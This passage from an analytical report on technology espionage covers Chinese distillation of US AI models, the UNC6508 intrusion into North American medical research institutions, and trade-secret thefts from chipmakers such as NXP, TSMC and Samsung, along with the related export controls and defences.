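The answers are harder to call stolen trade secrets, because the lab sells them to customers. The model's hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because the lab conceals it. Even then, to prove economic espionage, prosecutors would have to show an intent to help a foreign state. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of that crime, but the judge overturned the verdict because he found that prosecutors hadn't proved that intent. Most of the public evidence on distillation shows companies trying to improve products they sell.

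China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations in July 2026, just after Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The ministry said Washington had no factual or legal grounds for its threats and accused the US of "AI hegemonism", according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. It also alleged double standards, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*.

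The ministry named no American companies in the statement as reported. The comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because some Chinese developers let people distil their models, which American labs forbid. DeepSeek's licence for R1, for instance, expressly allows it.

The charge of double standards is stronger when applied to training data in general. American labs trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Lichtenberg (2026) described the argument over Anthropic's February accusations as part of a longer debate about where fraud ends and standard practice begins. A lab's own conduct does not excuse fake accounts, but it makes it awkward for the lab to argue that learning from someone else's text is theft.

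CNAS suggests that the campaigns may have been coordinated, because the three companies in the February report used similar methods. A simpler explanation is that the companies used the same kinds of resellers. CNAS has better evidence that the state benefits, since the Chinese armed forces and security services have adopted models from DeepSeek and others. But their use of these models doesn't show that the state directed how the companies made them.

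The resellers may also help Chinese spies. Some send their traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, and Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with the security services. The government could therefore demand to see what people ask American models, including questions that contain business plans or unpublished code. There is no public evidence that it has done so.

Distillers seem to choose targets much as the criteria predict. MiniMax switched to the newest Claude within a day, which fits the criterion of technology strength. According to the source in The Business Times, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta as Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, and the latest Google and Meta releases had become good enough to be worth copying. This is unusually direct evidence that ease of entry affects the choice of target, though it concerns a company's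 choices rather than an intelligence service's.

### Defences and their cost to ordinary users

The three agencies advise labs to detect suspicious accounts, share what they learn with one another, and "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Altering answers is attractive because a distiller may not notice that they are slightly worse, whereas it will respond to a ban by opening another account.

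An honest customer wrongly flagged as a distiller may not notice altered answers either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has five million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the other accounts. It would flag 21,600 distillers and nearly 24,900 honest customers, so most of the people getting altered answers would be honest customers. They could appeal if they lost their accounts, but not if they didn't know that the lab had made their code subtly worse. A lab could reduce the harm by altering only the reasoning it displays, or by requiring much stronger evidence before it alters an answer.

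Hiding a model's reasoning makes wrong answers harder for every user to check, particularly in mathematics and programming, where one bad step can spoil the result. Stricter identity checks affect fewer users. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because distillers had most often exploited those programmes.

Sharing information raises privacy problems. Many customers use Claude or GPT through a cloud company such as Amazon, which promises not to show their prompts or the answers to the model's maker. Anthropic may therefore see little of a campaign that runs through Amazon. CNAS proposes that companies exchange account details, network addresses and digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves. A distiller could defeat simple fingerprints by rewording each prompt, so the companies would have to combine them with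 other signs. The companies also want the government to assure them that sharing would not break competition or privacy law.

Excluding China from the market weakens the labs' own security. Many ordinary Chinese programmers want Claude and can get it only through the same resellers that distillers use. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude had completed more than 50,000 sales. These customers' payments fund the infrastructure distillers rely on, and their traffic makes the distillers harder to detect.

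### Sanctions and legislation

In April 2026, Congress began work on the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously on 22 April. The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and it would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

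The administration has been slower to punish anyone. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. A government committee had approved adding DeepSeek to that list in 2025, but officials held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*.

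A listing might not stop distillation, because existing export controls do not cover it, as Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in Fortune. The Commerce Department does not treat a model's answers as an export it can control, so an American company could lawfully keep answering a blacklisted firm's questions. CNAS wants the president to close this gap by emergency order, sanctioning the resellers first and then the Chinese developers if the copying continues.

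The US government has done more to restrict access to chips. Since 19 November 2026, some overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent advanced computing power above a threshold roughly equivalent to 750 Nvidia H100 chips to companies with headquarters in China. VOA reports that operators already renting it out have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule limits how much a company can do with the answers it has collected from a model, though it does not mention them. Moonshot has responded by looking for more computing power in Europe.

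## Universities and hospitals: the UNC6508 campaign for AI research

Much AI research takes place outside the companies that sell AI, including at universities and hospitals that train models to read scans or look for new drugs. Some of these institutions also work for the armed forces. In June 2026 Google disclosed that a hacking group it links to China had broken into such institutions in the United States and Canada and searched their email for AI, among many other subjects. Google calls the group UNC6508. "UNC" stands for "uncategorised", because Google has not matched the group to a known one.

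The fullest account of the campaign is by Google researchers Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026), in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*. The researchers do not name or count the victims, but say the targets include well-known hospitals, academic centres, military health institutions, professional bodies and health regulators. Together, these organisations have research budgets in the billions of dollars.

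### From a survey tool to the email system

The group repeatedly targeted REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build databases and online surveys. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running beside the current one, and Google saw the group looking for old versions with known flaws. According to CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that's been lurking in networks undetected*, REDCap received several patches for critical flaws in 2023, the year of the first known break-in. Google could not confirm exactly how the hackers got in.

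Whitsell and colleagues describe in detail one intrusion at a medical research university. The hackers entered its REDCap server in September 2023 and three months later installed their own malware, which recorded the usernames and passwords of people logging in. The malware also copied itself into each new version of REDCap, so updating the software did not remove it.

More than a year after the break-in, the hackers used passwords stolen from REDCap to get into an administrator's account on the wider network. This was possible because someone had used the same password in both places, a common mistake. If ten administrators log in to a research database and each has a one in ten chance of having reused a password, the chance that at least one has is 65 per cent.

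The hackers then used the administrator's account to set up an email rule. Many office email systems let administrators scan messages for particular words, usually to enforce company policy. This rule sent a blind copy of every matching message to a Gmail account the hackers controlled. They named it "Patroit", presumably a misspelling of "Patriot". Google had not seen Chinese-linked hackers steal data this way before. The theft was hard to spot because the rule used a normal feature of the email system and the hackers logged in from American internet addresses.

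### Fourteen months or twenty-six?

UT Austin's *A hidden hand in the research lab* (2026) gives the length of the spying as 14 months in its headline, but dates it from September 2023 to November 2025, a span of 26 months. Google's report supports the dates, which cover all the known activity at the medical research university. Google's phrase "more than a year" describes how long the hackers went undetected before they used the stolen passwords to enter the internal network.

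The figure of 14 months does not appear in Google's report. It may be a subtraction error, since 14 months is the time from September 2024 to November 2025. It is also about the longest the email rule could have been running, because the hackers created the rule more than a year after they broke in.

The earliest break-in Google knows of in the campaign was in September 2023, but Google gives November 2025 as the end of activity only at this university. Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* applies both dates to the whole campaign. CyberScoop reports that the group is still active.

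Twenty-six months is about eighty times the ten-day median for attackers in 2023. Whitsell told CyberScoop that the known victims are probably "only a fraction of a larger campaign".

### What the keywords show

The email rule searched for nearly 150 keywords and other terms, according to Reuters. They covered military strategy, foreign policy, advanced technology and medical research. Google says the group wanted information on topics including artificial intelligence, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes and the operations of the US military's Indo-Pacific Command. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Target Medical, Military, and AI Research in North America* adds naval assets and diplomatic bodies. The search terms also included the email addresses and phone numbers of people who work in these fields.

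Most of the terms concerned defence and technology, which is odd for a list used at a medical university. The hackers may have used the same list on every victim, including some outside medicine that Google has not found. They may also have been interested in the university's correspondents. The rule checked both incoming and outgoing mail, so if a defence official wrote to a researcher, the hackers could read the message without breaking into the official's own network.

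The most revealing term is "Chikungunya", a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in the Chinese province of Guangdong beginning in July 2025. If that outbreak is why the virus was on the list, someone wrote or revised the list nearly two years after the break-in. Spelling errors in several other terms also suggest that a person maintained it by hand. Many states would want to know about American military strategy, but fewer would have a sudden interest in this virus. The clue is not conclusive, because chikungunya occurs in many countries and a medical university is an obvious place to look for research on it.

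The keywords show what the hackers wanted, which may differ from what they got. UT Austin describes the stolen material as spanning medical research, defence and infectious disease, but those are the subjects of the search terms, and not necessarily of the emails collected. A rule that matched the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a university's email in 2025 would have collected many newsletters and seminar invitations.

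### How firmly the campaign is tied to China

Google's "high confidence" covers only the claim that a single group, UNC6508, carried out the break-ins. Google bases this on overlapping infrastructure, the repeated use of the same malware on REDCap servers, and the choice of medical and defence research as targets.

Google says the group's priorities align with those of earlier Chinese state espionage, but it does not give a separate confidence level for the group's link with the Chinese state or name an agency or contractor. Luke McNamara, deputy chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Reuters that the methods were also broadly consistent with many years of Chinese-linked hacking. Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning such hacking.

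This reasoning is partly circular, as in the Night Dragon case, so the hackers' interest in AI is weak evidence of what China wants. The published technical evidence does not settle the matter either, because the hijacked routers that carried the group's traffic do not point to China in particular and the email rule was new. Google may have stronger, unreleased evidence. Even without it, the campaign shows that a capable espionage group thought it worth searching a medical university's email for AI research.

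### Google's findings in September

On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a broader review of AI and hacking, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the review found that state-sponsored groups and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. The victims included AI companies and organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare. UNC6508 was one of the state-sponsored groups.

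Reports of extortion cases give more detail about what was stolen. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that one gang took drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and threatened to publish both unless it was paid. SecurityBrief describes another case, in which attackers took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Since criminals also steal AI models, the theft of one from a hospital is not by itself a sign of state espionage. The known cases probably overstate the criminals' share, however, because gangs have to tell their victims what they have taken, while spies try to stay hidden.

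UNC6508's search for AI research in hospitals is consistent with Google Threat Intelligence Group's statement in February that it had seen no state-linked group attack frontier models directly. SecurityWeek says Google mentioned UNC6508 in a report that same month, so Google already knew about the group. So far, Google has seen state-linked hackers seek AI research in places that are easier to enter than a frontier lab.

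Google also suspects UNC6508 of running open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, on its victims' cloud machines. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) explains that the victim supplies the computing power and that no outside AI company can monitor the requests. Secrecy probably mattered more than the free computing power, because a state can easily afford the few chips needed to run such a model. The hackers could have used a model to sort or translate stolen documents before sending them out, though this is a guess.

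Research institutions are good places to hide this activity because they already use a lot of computing power. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that victims in similar cases involving criminals have faced hundreds of thousands in fraudulent cloud charges. Ticong connects the cloud activity to the group's wider interest in AI, but hackers who use AI do not necessarily want to steal AI research.

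### Why look for AI research in a hospital?

The most obvious reason to target universities and hospitals is that they are easy to break into. Their research databases often have to be reachable from outside because patients and partner hospitals enter data in them. UT Austin advises universities to look for REDCap servers that research groups have set up without telling the central IT department, which cannot patch a server it doesn't know about. In the expected-gain formula, a high chance of success can make up for less valuable secrets.

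Hospitals also have data that AI developers struggle to get elsewhere. A model that reads scans may need thousands of examples labelled by doctors, and privacy rules keep most of these off the open internet. Medical records are personal data, which gives spies another reason to take them. Military health institutions may know which units are fit to deploy, so they also meet the criterion of government and military work.

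Unpublished research has limited value to spies because academics publish most of their successful work. A spy who steals a result nine months before the paper appears gains nine months at most. In AI the lead is often shorter, because many researchers post their papers online as soon as they finish them. Spies gain more by stealing the results of failed experiments, which scientists seldom write up, and work that a military contract keeps secret.

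Universities also have much less computing power than frontier labs and know less about training the largest models. A state would learn little from a hospital about building a better chatbot, but it might learn a good deal from a research university about building AI that diagnoses disease or steers drones.

### Was AI the aim?

AI was probably one of the group's several standing interests. Whitsell told Cybersecurity Dive that the group sought information on "a broad scope of objectives", including medical research, American defence strategy and advanced technology such as autonomous defence and uncrewed vehicles. These topics involve AI mainly through its military uses. He also told CyberScoop that some unconfirmed evidence pointed to a large group with several sub-teams, which would help explain why one list covered both warships and a tropical virus.

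The hackers got in through REDCap, which is medical software, and this also suggests a purpose broader than AI research. If they had mainly wanted AI research, they would more likely have started with computer science departments or code repositories. But they may simply have used the software they knew how to break into.

Google's September review gave AI more prominence than this evidence supports. Infosecurity Magazine, summarizing the review, wrote that UNC6508 "specifically targets proprietary AI research" and did not mention the group's other interests. The emphasis may be there because the review was about AI, rather than because the hackers had changed what they were doing.

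The campaign is therefore stronger evidence for two of the criteria, ease of entry and government and military work, than for technology strength. An institution can also lose its AI research without being a leader in AI, because a group that breaks in for medical or military information can take the AI work with little extra effort.

### Defences for open institutions

A university could adopt most of the defences that would have helped without becoming less open. Google recommends a second login step that resists phishing, especially for administrators. That would probably have stopped the hackers from using a stolen password to reach the email system, but it would not have protected the data on the REDCap server, which they had already entered by another route.

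Google also tells institutions to install new versions of REDCap and remove old ones. An institution that is already infected has to search for the malware as well, because it survives updates. Ticong points out that changing a stolen password does not undo what the thief did with the account. The institution still has to look for unfamiliar forwarding rules, new servers and computing jobs that nobody claims.

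Checking email rules takes little work because administrators create few of them. A system could notify every administrator when one of them adds a rule that sends mail outside the institution. The hackers might then have had to control all of those accounts to keep "Patroit" secret. Alerts for sensitive words in outgoing mail would raise more false alarms, because researchers legitimately send such words to colleagues elsewhere all day.

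Closing institutions to outsiders would be much more disruptive. If a hospital took its research database off the internet, patients could not fill in surveys from home and partner hospitals would need another way to share trial data. Barring foreign students or collaborators would deprive research groups of talent, and it would not have stopped the intrusion Google described, in which UNC6508 needed no insider.

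A better compromise is to separate the few projects that need secrecy from the rest. A university could keep military research and unreleased models on a network with its own accounts and passwords, while leaving ordinary research easy to reach. Researchers on those projects would find it harder to work with outsiders and would have to keep sensitive details out of their ordinary email, where a rule like "Patroit" could still find them.

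## Chipmakers and their equipment suppliers

UNC6508 looked for AI research in places that were easy to get into. Chip companies usually guard their secrets better, but they know how to make things that China wants and cannot buy. Over the past decade, hackers and employees have taken chip designs, production recipes and equipment files from companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Some of these hackers and employees probably worked for a state, while others were helping a competitor or supplier. In one such case, a Taiwanese court sentenced a man to ten years in prison over a leak to a Japanese firm.

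### The supply chain and its gaps

Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train large AI models, and Google designs its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, building their circuits on silicon discs called wafers. It prints the circuit patterns with lithography machines, which use light. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Other machines coat, etch and clean the wafers. Japan's Tokyo Electron sells these to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, according to Fortune (2025), and competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research.

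An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips that supplies data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. TSMC also leads in advanced packaging, the last step, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

| Step | What China lacks | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Processors as good as Nvidia's best, in large numbers | US licences for the most powerful chips |
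| Lithography | EUV machines | Dutch licences, which also cover some older machines |
| Other equipment | The most precise tools | US, Japanese and Dutch licences |
| Fabrication | Large-scale production of the most advanced chips | US limits on the AI chips TSMC can make for Chinese customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | The newest generations, in large numbers | US controls since December 2024 |
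| Packaging | TSMC's experience, though the gap is narrower | Mostly indirect, through controls on chips, memory and tools |

Chinese factories partly make up for the lack of EUV by printing a pattern in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which is slower and ruins more chips. ASML has never supplied EUV machines to China, and the Dutch government began restricting some DUV machines in 2023, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*. In January 2024 ASML said it did not expect to get licences that year to sell China its most advanced immersion machines, the best DUV type. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that the company expected to lose 10 to 15 per cent of its Chinese equipment sales as a result.

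China still buys a lot of the chipmaking equipment it is allowed to buy. It accounted for 33 per cent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion.

Russia is much further behind at every step, and European sanctions stop companies from helping it catch up. Russia would benefit even from chip technology that TSMC stopped considering advanced long ago.

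### Two years inside NXP

NXP is a Dutch company that makes chips for cars, phones and payment cards. Its designs would be less useful to an AI company than Nvidia's, but their theft is one of the best-documented cases of hackers stealing chip designs. The hacking group Chimera was in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020, reading employees' messages and stealing designs, according to CFR's *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023).

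The hackers logged in with NXP employees' accounts. They found account details in earlier leaks from services such as LinkedIn and Facebook, according to NL Times' *Chinese spies had acces to Dutch chip maker NXP's systems*, and guessed passwords by brute force. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reports that they got past the second login step by changing the phone numbers that received the accounts' security codes.

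NXP noticed the hackers only after the same group attacked Transavia, a Dutch airline. The group also broke into seven Taiwanese chip companies, according to Innovation Origins. The newspaper NRC revealed the NXP theft in November 2023, more than three years after the hackers had left. NXP confirmed that it had lost intellectual property but said it had suffered no material damage. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers sneakily stole secrets from Dutch chip company* reports that NXP was not very worried about the thieves copying its chips. NXP may be right, but it also had an interest in reassuring its customers.

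CFR lists China as the suspected sponsor. The choice of victims somewhat supports this, because an intelligence service might want both chip designs and airline passenger records, while a rival chipmaker would have had no obvious use for an airline's data. But hackers working for several private clients could have chosen the same victims, so state involvement is likely but not proven.

### Phishing Taiwan's chip firms and the analysts who follow them

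In July 2025 the email security company Proofpoint reported that three Chinese state-sponsored groups had attacked Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. The report, *Phish and Chips*, describes each group's methods.

One group posed as a graduate student looking for a job. It used hijacked accounts at Taiwanese universities to write to recruiters at chip factories, testing firms and suppliers, and attached a CV that installed malware. Recruiters are good targets because their job involves opening files from strangers. Another group tried to steal passwords by sending fake security warnings to a chip company it had already targeted in November 2024.

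The remaining group targeted investment analysts at large banks. It invented an investment firm, proposed a collaboration, and sent the analysts a link to malware. If a victim's computer looked interesting, the hackers installed a legitimate remote-management tool from Intel to keep control of it. Their typing errors suggest that they entered the commands by hand.

Analysts often know which factories are expanding, which customers have placed large orders and which suppliers are late, though they don't have blueprints. This information would help a government predict how an export ban might affect its own companies. Analysts may also be easier to reach than engineers, because their job involves talking to people outside their company. Of the seven criteria, onward access fits them best, though not perfectly, because an analyst's inbox contains information from many chip companies.

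Particle News reports that there were 15 to 20 targets and that Beijing denied involvement. Proofpoint based its attribution on some technical evidence as well as on who the victims were. The fake student's malware included a program that Proofpoint had previously seen only one Chinese state group use. Proofpoint still tracked the group behind the fake student separately from that one, because Chinese hackers often share tools and other details did not match.

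Some of the hackers may have been contractors. *Tall Tales* (2026), by the Toronto research group Citizen Lab, links infrastructure that Proofpoint had documented to a group that also phishes people abroad whom Beijing wants to watch. Citizen Lab thinks this group only breaks into email accounts, perhaps under a government contract, and leaves the rest of the work to others.

It is less certain that spying on the industry had increased. Proofpoint had seen only occasional attacks on chip firms before March 2025, and Tech Wire Asia (2025) quotes a Proofpoint researcher saying the company had never seen some of the victims targeted before. But Proofpoint mainly monitors email. It notes that many established Chinese groups had moved to attacking edge devices while new groups took up phishing, so part of the rise it saw could be a change in method.

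### TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets and a Japanese supplier

Chen Li-ming worked at TSMC on improving yield, the share of chips that work, before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From the second half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked two former colleagues for secrets about etching in TSMC's new 2-nanometre process. Etching removes material to leave the circuit behind.

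Tokyo Electron wanted TSMC to use its etching machines for mass production of 2-nanometre chips. According to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026), prosecutors said photographs of the secret material allowed Tokyo Electron to assess and improve its machines. TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Investigators later found more TSMC secrets about production methods for chips below 14 nanometres in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage.

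On 27 April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison. Three TSMC employees received six, three and two years, and a Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence. Taiwan's Supreme Court made the ten-year and six-year terms final on 30 July, as Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports.

The court also fined the Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million). It suspended the fine for three years on condition that the subsidiary pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. UDN's *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定* explains that the subsidiary had admitted the offence, cooperated with investigators and settled with TSMC. After the first indictments, Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the secrets had reached anyone else.

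The convictions were under Taiwan's National Security Act, but prosecutors described a commercial motive, and there is no public evidence that Japan's government was involved. Counting every conviction under a national security law as state espionage would therefore wrongly implicate Japan. The case supports the criteria of technology strength and ease of entry, because TSMC had something few others could make and Chen knew whom to ask for it. It also shows that valuable secrets can leak even between friendly countries with no embargo between them.

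This case shows that equipment suppliers hold some of TSMC's secrets. They have legitimate access to some customer secrets because they need to know how customers use their machines, and Tokyo Electron supplies several leading chipmakers. A state might therefore find it easier to break into a supplier than into TSMC.

### The 2026 indictment over documents meant for China

In a case with a clearer link to China, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager on 20 July 2026 for copying 21 documents and planning to use the information in China. According to AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets*, the prosecutors accused the manager of conspiring with a Hong Kong resident in 2023 and 2024 to set up CSMAC, a company in China that would analyse chip materials. The Hong Kong suspect has died, and prosecutors are seeking seven years in prison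 for the manager.

Prosecutors called it Taiwan's first case of alleged theft of "national core technologies" for use in China. They said TSMC itself had detected the copying and recovered all the duplicated documents. Files are easy to copy again, so nobody can be sure that TSMC recovered every copy, but the company seems to have acted before the documents reached a factory.

*Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged espionage network linked to China's military. This doesn't show that the manager worked for the network, and the state's role is unclear. Investigators often find one offence while looking for another, and a plan to start a company resembles Linwei Ding's plan to use Google's chip secrets.

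### Old files for Russia

German Aksenov, a Russian engineer, worked for Dutch chip companies including ASML and NXP between 2015 and 2024. He copied files from both firms' servers and gave a person in Russia information about setting up a chip production line. WorldECR's *Netherlands sentences engineer in landmark sanctions case* (2025) says he shared it from January 2023 to August 2024 using Signal, Telegram and Google Drive. The companies discovered the unauthorised access and reported it.

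In July 2025 a Rotterdam court sentenced Aksenov to three years in prison for computer intrusion and breaking EU sanctions. Prosecutors had asked for four years. They alleged that he sold manuals and took files to Moscow on USB sticks for the FSB, Russia's security service, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Former ASML employee gets jail sentence for leaking tech files*. The court acquitted him of carrying the USB sticks and of being paid. Aksenov admitted giving advice but denied being a spy, and said he kept the files for his own professional use.

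A Russian intelligence service may have been involved, but the court did not establish this. Russian spies have sought this kind of information before. Newsday reports that in 2020 the Dutch domestic intelligence service unmasked two Russian spies, one of whom was looking for information on AI, semiconductors and nanotechnology.

Russia had earlier tried to get Dutch chip technology openly. In 2012 the Russian state fund Rusnano invested €40 million in Mapper, a Dutch firm developing a lithography machine that used electron beams. The fund got 14 per cent of the company and a factory near Moscow that made parts for the machines, as Lupa.cz's *Raději to zničte, než aby to získali oni* recounts. Sanctions imposed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 ruled out further Russian funding. Aksenov had also worked at Mapper, according to The Insider's *Dutch court jails Russian engineer for 3 years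 over tech espionage*, though nothing suggests that he took the job on Moscow's behalf.

Some of Aksenov's information was outdated, but the judges considered this irrelevant. Duane Morris' *Netherlands* (2025) quotes them as saying that old information can be very valuable to a country with much less knowledge. This may be consistent with the East German evidence, in which stolen information helped most where the gap was small. A country far behind may get more from an old production manual than from a new one, because it has a better chance of building what the old one describes. A spy for Russia may therefore prefer a firm's older files, and a company that guards only its newest technology would leave those files exposed.

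### Samsung's memory recipe and CXMT

CXMT is China's leading maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers. DRAM chips are also stacked to make high-bandwidth memory. South Korean prosecutors say former Samsung employees helped build CXMT from the beginning. According to DigiTimes, a former Samsung department head named Kim obtained, with help from Samsung insiders, the company's technical data for CXMT's first development work. Other former Samsung employees later held senior jobs at CXMT.

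DigiTimes' *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* reports that Kim received seven years in prison for leaking 18-nanometre DRAM technology. South Korea's Supreme Court sent his case back because the lower courts had wrongly treated separate offences as one. The retrial ended in April 2026 with a sentence of six years and four months, according to Miami Herald's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

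The day before, another court sentenced a former Samsung researcher to seven years for leaking memory technology to CXMT. He was one of ten people indicted in 2025, according to Emirates 24/7's *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* reports that he supplied more than 600 production steps for 10-nanometre DRAM and received about $2 million.

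Small errors add up over that many steps. If each of 600 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only 55 per cent of the chips would survive. If each step ruined one in ten thousand, 94 per cent would survive. A factory that starts with Samsung's settings can skip much of the trial and error needed to make that improvement, although it still has to adjust the settings to its own machines.

The leaks directly benefited CXMT, a rival firm. The Chinese state also gained, because the city government of Hefei has funded CXMT, but that doesn't show that officials ordered the leaks. The charges did not require South Korean prosecutors to prove that officials had done so.

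### Why EUV is harder to steal than memory technology

CXMT could use Samsung's recipe because it could buy much of the same foreign equipment, hired people who had used that equipment, and had the money to practise. China has also hired chip engineers to work on lithography, but by July 2026 it had still not found a substitute for ASML's EUV technology, according to Lupa.cz.

No single company knows how to make every part of an EUV machine. ASML depends on many suppliers, including the German firm Zeiss, which makes its lenses and mirrors. An engineer who left ASML with a full set of drawings could explain where a mirror goes and how accurate it has to be, but probably not how to polish it, because much of that is tacit knowledge held at Zeiss.

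A state that wanted to build its own EUV machine would therefore have reason to spy on ASML's suppliers as well as on ASML. A small firm that makes a single essential part, and is little known outside the industry, might have weaker security and only a few dozen people who understand how to make that part. Such a firm would be a likely target by the criteria of both technology strength and ease of entry.

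### Smuggled chips as a sign of demand

Smugglers buy chips and move them illegally across borders. This is not espionage, because it doesn't require obtaining secrets, but it shows how badly Chinese buyers want the hardware. In October 2025, a Houston businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The Cipher Brief reports that more than $50 million of the funding came from China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips.

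The Cipher Brief also cites reports from December 2025 that DeepSeek was training a model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Smugglers allegedly set up data centres in South-East Asia, waited for inspectors to approve them, then took them apart and shipped the servers to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this, although it was developing a way to verify where its chips are.

These smuggling cases are good evidence of a technology gap, because buyers would not take such risks for chips they could replace at home. They don't show that China also steals chip designs. Smuggling may even reduce the incentive to do so, since buyers can use smuggled chips immediately but would need a factory like TSMC's to make chips from a stolen design.

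The Cipher Brief goes further and argues that China's outside sources have made its lack of chip factories "moot". That is hard to believe while Chinese AI companies are still short of computing power. Smuggled chips also don't help a country make the next generation of chips.

### Do export controls increase spying?

A state that cannot buy a machine has more reason to steal the knowledge to build it. Proofpoint thinks American and Taiwanese export controls probably made Chinese intelligence collectors give chips a higher priority, and East Germany's request for a 1-megabit chip came while it was under a Western embargo. But the controls cannot have started China's spying on chipmakers, because Chimera broke into NXP in 2017 and the main American controls on AI chips and the machines that make them date only from October 2022. Beijing had made chips a national priority in 2015, in Made in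 China 2025.

The timing of the phishing Proofpoint reported doesn't help much either. The phishing rose in March 2025, three months after one set of American export controls but more than two years after the most important set. A proper test would compare attacks on firms under the controls with attacks on similar firms outside them.

Controls can also make stolen information less useful. In the expected-gain formula, they raise V, the value of the secret, but may lower u, the share of that value the thief can realise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a production recipe is worth 10 to a chipmaker that can buy foreign equipment and realise 60 per cent of that value. A ban on the equipment might double the recipe's value to 20 but cut the share the chipmaker can realise to 20 per cent, so the gain would fall from 6 to 4. A spy would then have more reason to look for knowledge of how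 to build or repair the equipment.

The MATCH Act, an American bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If they did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions. CNews' *Готовим меры против США* (2026) reports that in late November Congress was considering adding the bill to the defence legislation due for a vote in December. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories' yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Repair manuals, drawings of spare parts and experienced service engineers would then become much more valuable to China.

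The Dutch government opposes the bill and fears that it would speed up China's efforts to make its own machines. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has given the same warning about further restrictions in general. ASML has a financial interest in opposing them, since Dassen estimates that a complete servicing ban could cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, but the warning could still be right.

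Export controls may still be worth having even if they lead to more spying. A state that steals the plans for a machine may try for years to build it and fail, whereas a company that buys the machine gets one that works and people to maintain it. The extra espionage is still a drawback, and governments that adopt controls should expect to spend more on protecting the firms being targeted.

### Defences in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

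The employers themselves found the thefts in both TSMC cases and in Aksenov's. Yvo Amar, a Dutch lawyer quoted by WorldECR, says authorities find such transfers extremely difficult to trace. He adds that employers are increasingly willing to report them, partly because reporting makes employers less likely to be prosecuted. NXP, by contrast, did not tell the public about Chimera.

Companies can't rely only on software that detects copying, because it misses photographs of a screen, as in the Tokyo Electron case. But the photographer has to open the document first, so a company that checks who opens which documents can still notice an engineer reading about a process they don't work on. It can also ask its suppliers to delete confidential material when a project ends. Former employees who now work for suppliers need particular attention, because their old colleagues know them and may see sharing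 information with them as a favour rather than a leak.

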